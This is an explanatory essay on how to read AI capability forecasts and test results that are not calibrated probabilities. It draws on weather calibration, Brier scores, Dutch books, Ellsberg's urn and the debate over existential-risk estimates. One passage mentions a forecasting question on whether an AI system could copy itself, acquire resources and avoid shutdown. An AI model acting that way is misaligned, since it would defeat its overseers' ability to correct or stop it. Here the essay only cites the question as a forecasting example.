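# How to read AI capability forecasts and test results that are not probabilities

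## What a calibrated probability is and why most claims about AI capabilities are not one

The public learns what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do mainly from tests and forecasts. A capability evaluation is a test of what a system can do under stated conditions, such as how many programming tasks it completes with a given set of tools. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Companies use both to decide whether to release a system, and governments use them to draft rules. Some results and forecasts give a percentage. Others give a range, a minimum, a story about the future or an admission that the testers could not rule something out. Very few are calibrated probabilities, meaning stated chances that match how often such events happen.

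### A weather forecaster's record

The usual illustration comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters state chances every day and soon find out whether it rained. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes checking a forecaster by taking all the days on which they put the chance of rain close to 30% and counting how often it rained. If it rained on about 30% of those days in the long run, and the other stated chances hold up in the same way, the forecaster is well calibrated. Similarly, if a forecaster attaches 75% to each of many temperature ranges, about three quarters of them should contain the day's actual maximum.

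This check doesn't depend on where the number came from. Dawid treats the 30% as a degree of belief, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programs that weather forecasters can form such beliefs reliably. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who quotes the long-term frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

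Real forecasts can be calibrated at some probabilities and not at others. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained, but when the forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. A user who knows this record can read "20%" as roughly one in twenty.

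To test whether a mismatch was more than bad luck, Bickel and Kim checked whether the observed frequency lay within f ± 2.58 × √(f(1 − f)/N), where f is the stated chance and N the number of forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would land outside that band about 1% of the time. The Weather Channel gave its same-day 20% on 4,930 occasions, so the band runs from 18.5% to 21.5%, and the observed 5.5% is far outside it. For 40 forecasts of 50%, the band runs from about 30% to 70%, wide enough to miss large errors. Narrowing it to five points either side takes about 660 forecasts. The formula also assumes that the forecasts are independent. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) points out that they are not, and that dependence widens the band further. Calibration is a matter of degree even where the conditions for it are about as good as they get.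 That paper used almost 13 million forecasts, and most of the US National Weather Service's stated chances for the warm season still failed the test.

Those conditions include a clear rule for deciding whether the event happened. Bickel and Kim counted it as rain if a named station recorded at least a hundredth of an inch within a fixed window of hours, so there was little room for dispute about the outcome.

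Anyone who trusts tomorrow's 60% because of last year's record also assumes that the method and the kind of question have stayed the same. The days themselves need not resemble each other, since Dawid notes that calibration does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. *What's the chance of rain?*, a table for converting The Weather Channel's chances into observed frequencies, gives an idea of what happens when the method changes. In the American South in the warm season, a 60% chance stated one day ahead meant rain 65% of the time, while a 60% chance stated nine days ahead meant rain 26% of the time. The company, the website and the event were the same. But according to Bickel and Kim, human forecasters there rarely adjusted anything beyond six days, so the longer-range figures came from computer systems.

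### What is missing for AI

Forecasts of AI capabilities fall short on all of these conditions, most clearly on the number of resolved cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under researchers' direction, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Forecasters do have records on short-term, precise questions, such as whether a system will pass a given score by a given year. Nobody knows whether skill at those questions carries over to long-term, vague ones, and the nine-day rain forecasts are a reason for caution.

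A single resolved case is weak evidence about which forecasts were better. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. If AI solved one by then, the result would favor the higher forecast by a factor of 81/30, or 2.7. For comparison, one toss that lands heads favors a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2.

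AI systems also change faster than anyone can build up a track record for them. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, four leading laboratories each released a major new model, and each briefly topped some rankings before the next displaced it. By the time a tester has spent a year learning how well scores predict performance in real work, few people still use the systems tested. The findings may apply to newer systems, but that is a further assumption.

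Forecasters also mean different things by AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use for AGI and related terms, among them the economic one above, the automation of AI research, and changes to society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition can greatly change the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since people who share a definition and the same data still reach very different dates. But without an agreed test of whether the event occurred, we couldn't check the calibration of even a long list of forecasts.

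### Randomness and ignorance

A brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates a further difficulty with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. What is the probability of rolling a star? You might say 1/3, on the guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. How confident can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? Only one side in six certainly has one, so 1/6. Could a star come up? Four sides might have one, so 4/6. (In evidence theory the last two figures are called belief and plausibility.)

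The roll is random, and studying the die won't change that. We are uncertain about the hidden sides because we haven't seen them. Turning the die over would remove that uncertainty, and all three questions would then have the same answer. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and adds that frequencies in a sample cannot express uncertainty that comes from ignorance. To express it, an assessor has to state a judgment and should say how strong the knowledge behind it is.

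CSET holds that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty in AI risk. This seems right for capabilities, at least for the large questions. A model's answers vary between attempts, and repeated trials measure that variation well. But whether an existing model could help a novice carry out a dangerous procedure is a fact about the model and the novice that more work could uncover. Rain forecasters also lack a lot of information, but they have learned from thousands of past days how often they are wrong.

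### Numbers that resemble a chance

If a system completes 70% of the tasks in a test, that figure describes only those tasks, with their particular wording and the tools provided. It is not necessarily the chance that the system will complete the next task someone gives it. The system may succeed every time at seven types of task and fail every time at three others, in which case its chance of completing any given task is close to 100% or close to zero.

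Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a test score is evidence of a capability only given some theory of what it means to be capable. Most AI evaluations implicitly rely on the simplest such theory, classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε, with errors that average zero and are unrelated to ability. Ability is then the average over the questions, and every question counts equally. Item response theory instead gives each question a difficulty b and a weight a, and sets the chance of a correct answer at σ(aθ − b), where θ is now an underlying ability and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Under this theory, two systems with the same number of right answers can differ in ability, depending on which questions they missed.

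Jo and Wilson applied classical test theory and item response theory to seven open-source language models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but item response theory assigned it a lower ability on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. The researchers also used theories that divide ability into separate skills. When they added "world knowledge" to the list of skills, some wrong answers counted against that instead of against social reasoning, so the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers hadn't changed. Classical test theory and item response theory generally ranked the models consistently, so these discrepancies may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model did better. They do matter to someone who wants to know what the better model can do.

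Testing theories built for humans treat mistakes as noise, but an AI system's answers shift systematically when someone rephrases a question, changes a setting or puts other text before it. Benchmark writers usually word each question only one way, so the score mixes ability with the effect of that wording, and adding more questions in the same style will not separate the two. Averaging over many rephrasings helps to the extent that they resemble what real users would write, but nobody knows exactly what that is.

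Jo and Wilson object when people use benchmark scores beyond their original purpose, as evidence of general progress or safety. They accept much of two defenses of benchmarks. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick comparison and work well enough if they track what developers find useful. The second is that a score only needs to predict behavior in real use, however one interprets it. They propose that evaluators publish a card with each result that states what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, which sources of variation the test averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory.

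A confidence level is even easier to mistake for a chance. If a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, the standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 200 tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate, provided the assumptions hold. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 53% and 67%. A second team might test the same model with better prompts and get an interval of 70% to 82%. If both teams are trying to measure the same quantity, the model's full ability, the two intervals cannot both contain it. Both calculations may be correct, but they account only for luck in the choice of tasks. Poor prompts, or test questions that leaked into the training data, can put the true value outside the interval without changing the 95%.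 Many evaluations omit even this estimate of uncertainty. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools, 75% of the results came with no estimate of variability.

The share of experts who say an event is likely is a proportion of people, not the probability of the event. If ten experts each think an event has a 60% chance, all ten will say it is likely, and a headline could report unanimous agreement even though each expert sees a 40% chance that it won't happen. Experts also read the same papers and talk to each other, so the tenth "yes" adds much less evidence than the first. And survey results include only the experts who reply, who may be more optimistic about their field than those who don't.

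### The forms that statements take

The table sets out six common forms. One example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, another comes from the AI developer Anthropic, and the rest appear in the RAND report. METR's figure is a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a system will succeed half the time.

| Form | What the speaker asserts | What would prove it wrong | What it leaves open | Example |
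|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The true value is at least this high | A sound measurement below it | How much higher the value is | METR: a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" |
| Failure to rule out | The evidence so far does not exclude this | Evidence, available at the time, that did exclude it | How likely it is | Anthropic, May 2025: it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards |
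| Interval | The value lies in this range, often at a stated confidence level | A value outside the range, if the speaker claimed certainty; otherwise too many misses over many intervals | Where in the range it lies, and whether the assumptions hold | Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032 |
| Scenario | Events could run this way, and planners should consider it | A step that could not happen | How likely it is, and what else could happen | Sarma and colleagues: rapid progress inside laboratories with little immediate effect on the economy |
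| Conditional forecast | If one thing happens, another will follow | The first without the second | Whether the first will happen | Davidson's 2023 model: if AI can automate most of the mental labor in research, even modest early automation speeds progress substantially |
| Subjective probability | The speaker believes this to a stated degree | No single outcome, unless the figure was 0 or 100%; only a long record | Whether this speaker's figures match frequencies | Median of AI researchers surveyed in 2023: a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform people at every task |

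Ministers, regulators and company boards receive statements in all of these forms, sometimes several about the same system. They must act before anyone can assemble a track record like The Weather Channel's, so they need to know what they can infer from each form.

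## The case for putting every forecast as a probability

Subjectivists would advise these ministers, regulators and boards to turn each statement into a probability, whether or not there is a track record. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something. They think people already act on these beliefs, even without putting numbers on them.

Suppose a company could spend $10 million on safeguards that would certainly prevent an accident costing $500 million. If only money matters, the safeguards are worth buying when the chance of the accident is above 10/500, or 2%. Directors who buy them because their testers "could not rule out" the accident are treating the chance as higher than 2%. Directors who decline are treating it as lower. Subjectivists say they may as well write a number down, so that others can argue with it. (One decision shows only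 which side of 2% the directors are on. It would take several, with different costs, to pin their belief down more closely.)

### Belief as a price

In a 1926 essay, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey used this link between belief and action to measure belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did the same independently a few years later. In the simplest version, a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 30 cents, her degree of belief in the event is 30%.

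De Finetti claimed that probability does not exist in a 1974 preface, which Wagenmakers annotates in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*. De Finetti meant that probabilities describe what people know and don't know, and that the world contains no further quantity for them to match. The uncertain thing can be a future event, a half-forgotten past one or the result of a calculation nobody has done. Someone guessing the 2,001st digit of π is in the same position as someone guessing a random digit. On this view, people can also have a degree of belief about what an existing AI model can do, even though the answer, like the digit, is already settled.

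Harold Jeffreys also treated probabilities as degrees of belief, but he denied that the chance of a 5 in the 10,000th place of *e* is one in ten. He held that the probability is either 0 or 1, because mathematics settles the digit. Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti and asks why we should treat all of mathematics as known when we guess a digit if we don't treat all of physics as known when we guess a coin toss.

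### Bets that lose whatever happens

Degrees of belief are probabilities only if they obey certain rules. None can be below zero, a certainty gets 100%, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. The best-known argument for obeying these rules uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money overall whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster is asked when AI will first run a software company without human help. She gives 30% to "before 2030", 40% to "in the 2030s" and 60% to "later or never". Each figure might sound reasonable on its own. But she should be willing to pay 30, 40 and 60 cents for three tickets, each worth $1 if its answer is correct. The tickets cost her $1.30 in total and exactly one will pay out, so she loses 30 cents whatever happens. If her figures had added up to 80%, a bookmaker could have bought the same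 three tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose figures obey the rules of probability.

Someone who breaks the rules values the same thing differently depending on how it is presented. The three tickets together amount to a dollar, but she would pay $1.30 for them and only $1 for a dollar. That is a fault in her judgment even if she never meets a bookmaker. Ramsey's own remarks suggest this reading of the betting argument, which is better than treating the loss of money as the fault. She can refuse to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that a bookmaker who took the opposite side by mistake would give her a sure gain.

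This reading still assumes that the values of separate bets add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The reading also assumes that each person has one price at which they would either buy or sell. If our forecaster would pay at most 20 cents for any of the tickets and sell none for less than 50 cents, these bets can't guarantee her a loss, and she has no single probability to report. Subjectivists who want one number from every forecaster need a further reason for it.

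Obeying the rules of probability doesn't make a forecast accurate, either. If a forecaster gave 98% to "before 2030" and 1% to each of the other answers, no bookmaker could use those probabilities to set up bets that guaranteed the forecaster a loss, but the forecast might still be badly wrong. Subjectivists accept this, and point out that logic doesn't supply true premises either. They expect accuracy to come from evidence and from checking forecasts against what happened.

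### Keeping score

The usual way to check probability forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives its modern form as the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

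Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether AI systems will pass ten different tests by the end of the year. Ana gives 90% every time and Ben gives 60%. The systems pass six. Ana's score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33, and Ben's is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, where lower is better. Ana would have done better by saying 50% every time. If her 90% had been right and the ten results independent, six or fewer passes would have had about a 1% chance, so she has good reason to lower her next forecasts. A third forecaster, Cal, said "likely" all ten times. Cal can say that "likely" means six out of ten, and could have said the same about nine out of ten, so the result gives Cal no reason to change later forecasts.

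Ben's score is hardly better than a coin's, because he didn't distinguish between the tests. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, showed what distinguishing is worth with ten real rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, whereas a forecaster who said 30% every time, which was exactly how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so these figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

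Brier also wanted a score that nobody could improve by exaggerating. Lower scores are better. If Ana believes 70% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.30. Whatever probability she believes, she can expect the best score by reporting it.

Scoring also provides a defense of the probability rules that doesn't involve betting. *Should we agree?* (2022) separates practical arguments for such rules, like the Dutch book, from arguments about accuracy. The forecaster who gave 30%, 40% and 60% shows how an accuracy argument works. If she took ten percentage points off each figure, she would have 20%, 30% and 50%, which add up to 100%, and the sum of her squared errors would fall by 0.03 whichever answer turned out to be true. For example, it would fall from 1.01 to 0.98 if AI ran a software company before 2030.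 So her original figures were less accurate than they could have been, and she could have known that without any evidence about AI.

### Hickman's defense

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, applied this way of thinking to AI in 2024. In a reply to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, she defended putting probabilities even on human extinction.

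Hickman first argues that probabilities communicate forecasts more clearly than words. Everyone in the debate makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and readers understand such words very differently. Numbers also let people say in advance what would change their minds. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the existential risk from AI at about one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%, because they already expected it.

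The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. The skeptic puts the risk today at one in a million, but a 1% chance of an attack, after which the risk would be one in a thousand, contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times that total. Hickman describes the skeptic's change as tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold change. A tenfold change would have been consistent. The slip is a small point in her favor, because nobody could have found a mistake if the skeptic had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

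Her second argument is that probabilities make forecasters accountable. When people state probabilities on short-term questions, others can see who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress, and those people deserve less trust when they dismiss it as hype. For extinction, this is the weakest part of the case, because skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to such a distant question.

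Her third argument is that readers can follow a number over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Over the next two months *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't move, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. It's hard to combine these statements into a single view. The Metaculus community's forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24.

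This is a good example of a forecast whose changes a government could have used. But it is only one case, and the invasion soon showed that the forecasters had been moving in the right direction. If the average estimate of extinction risk rises from 3% to 6%, we learn that forecasters have become more worried, but not whether they should be. Hickman cares less about the exact figures than about the events that would come before a catastrophe, and she regards probabilities as an addition to scenario planning. She also denies that forecasting a question requires many similar past cases. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear war to predicting the 2024 US election from only the few held before the rules changed in 1804, but still thought it worth asking how the odds would change if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

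### How far a number would move

A forecast of 50% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Forecasters with little evidence often use rounder numbers or vaguer words, but subjectivists object that this loses information. Rounding a best guess of 12% to "about 10%", for example, lowers any estimate of expected harm based on it by a sixth. Subjectivists would instead keep the best guess and add its resilience, meaning how far new evidence or further thought would probably move it. A forecaster might say "12%, but another five hours of research would probably move me by six points".

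One coin is fair, and another lands on one side 80% of the time, but you don't know which side. Your probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If the fair coin lands heads, your probability for its next toss stays at 50%, but if the biased coin lands heads, there is now an 80% chance that it favors heads, and your probability for its next toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

So the two 50%s call for different behavior, even for a strict subjectivist. If you could win $100 by calling a toss correctly, you would expect $50 with either coin. Watching one toss of the biased coin first would raise that to $68, so it would be worth paying up to $18 to watch, while watching the fair coin would be worth nothing. Similarly, a company with a fragile 50% about whether its model is dangerous has a reason to run more tests before release, if it has time. If it must decide today and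 can't change course later, the subjectivist would tell it to act on the 50% as it would on any other.

A forecast's resilience has to fit its probability. Someone who gives a danger a 0.1% probability can't also believe there is a one in ten chance that next month's tests will raise it to 10%, because that chance alone implies a probability of at least 1%. Hickman's skeptic failed the same check, which is also useful for reading test reports. A developer who says that a danger is very unlikely, and also that the next round of tests could easily reveal it, needs to change one of the two statements.

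How far a probability would move depends on the evidence, so a forecaster should say whether she means after an hour's thought, a new experiment or a year of progress. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts. Even strong evidence might leave such groups far apart. Seeing an event that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise the first group's forecast from 20% to 71%, but the second's only from 0.12% to about 1.2%. Subjectivists can reply that shared evidence would eventually bring the groups together, but that is little help to a government that has to act before enough of it arrives.

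### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described a choice in which, unlike with the biased coin, you can't learn anything before betting. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

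Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, because they know how many balls would win (30 and 60). But no set of probabilities fits both choices, because preferring red to black suggests that red is more likely than black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests that black is more likely than red.

The choices also break a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 built the standard theory of decisions with subjective probabilities. Under this rule, if two options pay the same amount when a yellow ball comes up, that amount shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Savage defended such rules by asking readers whether, on reflection, they wanted to follow them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, answered that many reasonable people don't want to follow them in cases like this, and that their choices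 are deliberate and orderly.

Subjectivists have several replies. One is that you might suspect the organizer will fill the urn to defeat whichever bet you choose. The chance of black would then differ between the two choices, and ordinary probabilities could explain both. Another is that you might dislike having to explain why you lost on a bet with unknown odds, so more than $100 is at stake. An official deciding whether to release an AI system could feel that way. But this reply is a little too convenient, because the theory would fit any choice if we assumed enough hidden motives.

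A better reply is that you can remove the effect of the unknown proportion by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. If there are b black balls, your chance of winning is ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90, which is exactly 1/3 whatever b is. Red gives the same chance, so it's hard to see why anyone should pay extra to bet on it. The ignorance does no harm if you can spread your bet over both possibilities. But this works only because black and yellow offer the same prize. A regulator does not face equal losses from releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one, and tossing a coin between the two policies won't reveal how dangerous the model is.

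The urn example also weakens the opening argument about the directors and their safeguards. No single probability of black fits the actions of someone who makes both of the common choices. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. A subjectivist can still advise the directors to settle on one number and act on it, but can't assume that they already had one.

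## The case that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists Hickman was answering, object to governments acting on people's degrees of belief about human extinction, though not to people holding them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, and without it the number would be worthless. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI because most of the probabilities we come across, such as an insurer's, are based on a method.

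Private investors can act on any odds they like, but a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it shouldn't base such restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would make companies and researchers give up something useful because of a speculative risk. A forecaster who gives only a probability of 10% hasn't explained why they should.

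### Where a number could come from

A forecaster could try to persuade a skeptic with past frequencies, a model of how the event would come about, or her own judgment. Car insurers use the frequency of accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to group. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, pointed out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency.

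People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction caused by AI by comparing such an extinction with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Data on AI itself wouldn't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's technology.

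Asteroid risk can be estimated with a model of the mechanism. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend the curve to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. People who start with different assumptions about asteroids should reach similar estimates because, as *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains, the data can outweigh the starting assumption. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI, which assume that it needs about as much as the brain. That assumption is much less well supported than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

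Even a good model's estimate leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but its author thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and that the risk would then be 10%. Her overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's, and nearly all of it comes from her guesses of 1% and 10%.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgment, which also has to draw on experience or theory. Where both are thin, Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can only make up a number. But people sometimes know more than they can explain, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in fields like geopolitics, a good track record can substitute for an explanation. Agreement among careful forecasters would also be somewhat reassuring, although they could all be wrong.

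### Forecasters who did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such agreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists skilled at forecasting, estimated the risks from the main threats to humanity. They had incentives to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

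In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the follow-up study with the two groups described earlier. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. The researchers asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion.

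At the start, the skeptics' median forecast was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%, a 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about 170-fold apart. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

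The 250-fold figure exaggerates how far experts disagree in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. The tournament's two medians were only about eightfold apart. The failure to converge is harder to dismiss, because the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The skeptics and the concerned group largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population, the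 skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on legitimacy, because a citizen can reasonably reject either starting point, and the forecasters couldn't give each other a decisive reason to switch.

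### A hundred quiet years

When forecasters disagree, events may eventually show which of them to trust, but for small risks this takes a very long time. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a hundred years pass without one. The chance of that was 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the first forecaster was right, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if the second was. The outcome is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower estimate, and it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for that ratio to reach 20. Yet a government that believed the higher estimate might reasonably spend ten times as much on prevention as one that believed the lower.

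The same calculation applies to the follow-up study. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will favor the skeptics' original forecast of 0.1% over the concerned group's 25% by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.75, or about 4 to 3. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be able to score the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about scoring rules by comparing two forecasters. Both know the true chance of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, because luck with the ordinary events affects the scores far more than the tiny differences on the rare ones.

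That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same events, they would tie on all those with chances above 1%, and roughly 80,000 events would be enough. About 800 of those would have chances below 1%. A patient organizer could find that many rare events, so the harder problem is still whether skill at predicting them carries over to predicting human extinction.

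Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also push the figures up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is probably one in a million, but sees a one in three chance that it is 3%. She can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 1%. A subjectivist would say that 1% is her probability and the right figure to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasts are too high.

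### How far this applies to capability forecasts

Most of these objections are weaker for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, because there are many past tests to learn from and many questions resolve within months or a few years. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 milestones due this year, and another gives 50% to each. If 16 of them happen, the results would favor the first forecaster by about 47 to 1 if the milestones were independent. The actual ratio would be lower, since one strong new model can reach several milestones at once. Even so, a single year could provide far more evidence about these two forecasters than a quiet century provides about the other pair.

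Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past skill at predicting milestones is evidence of future skill, and that governments can use such forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption. Whether forecasters deserve that trust depends on their record.

The questions that are easiest to score may not be the ones a government cares about. When the essay appeared, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They didn't think exam results could even show whether AI would replace workers.

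Good capability forecasts also wouldn't settle the argument about extinction. One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A health ministry could still use such a forecast to decide how soon hospitals need better computer security, because that decision depends on what the systems can do.

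### Policies for many futures

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They mainly propose building resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to find security flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

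They want stronger justification for policies that act before anyone has demonstrated a harm, that burden companies for what other people might do with their products, or that bypass the normal legislative process. They also doubt that restricting access would work for long, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. But they accept that a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth.

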